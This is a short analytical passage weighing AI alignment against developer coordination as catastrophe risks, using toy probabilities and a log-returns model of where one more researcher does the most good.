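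Solving alignment is enough to prevent catastrophe only if obedient systems would also help their owners cooperate. That is a reasonable hope, but it is untested. Suppose one kind of catastrophe happens only if AI is misaligned (a 40% chance) and developers fail to coordinate (an independent 50% chance). The risk is 20%, and halving either probability halves it. If there is also a separate 10% risk of catastrophic conflict between obedient systems, perfect alignment would remove the first risk but not the second.

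Whether misalignment is *most in need of extra work* depends on its importance and on how many people already work on it. Suppose 80% of the possible benefit comes from alignment and 20% from coordination, again with logarithmic returns. If 90 researchers work on alignment and 10 on coordination, one more person adds 0.8/90, or about 0.009, in alignment and 0.2/10, or 0.02, in coordination. The extra person does more good in coordination, even though alignment is four times as important. If the split were 60 to 40, the extra person would do more good in alignment. The added benefit is equal when alignment has four times as many researchers as coordination, so better data on the division of effort would be very useful.

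The value of adding researchers also depends on what they work on. Developers already have commercial reasons to fix faults that customers notice, so another person working on those may add little. They have less reason to look for a flaw that their rivals share, or to make a safeguard cheap enough for the least careful developer to adopt. Both kinds of misalignment work become more valuable as more developers reach the frontier.
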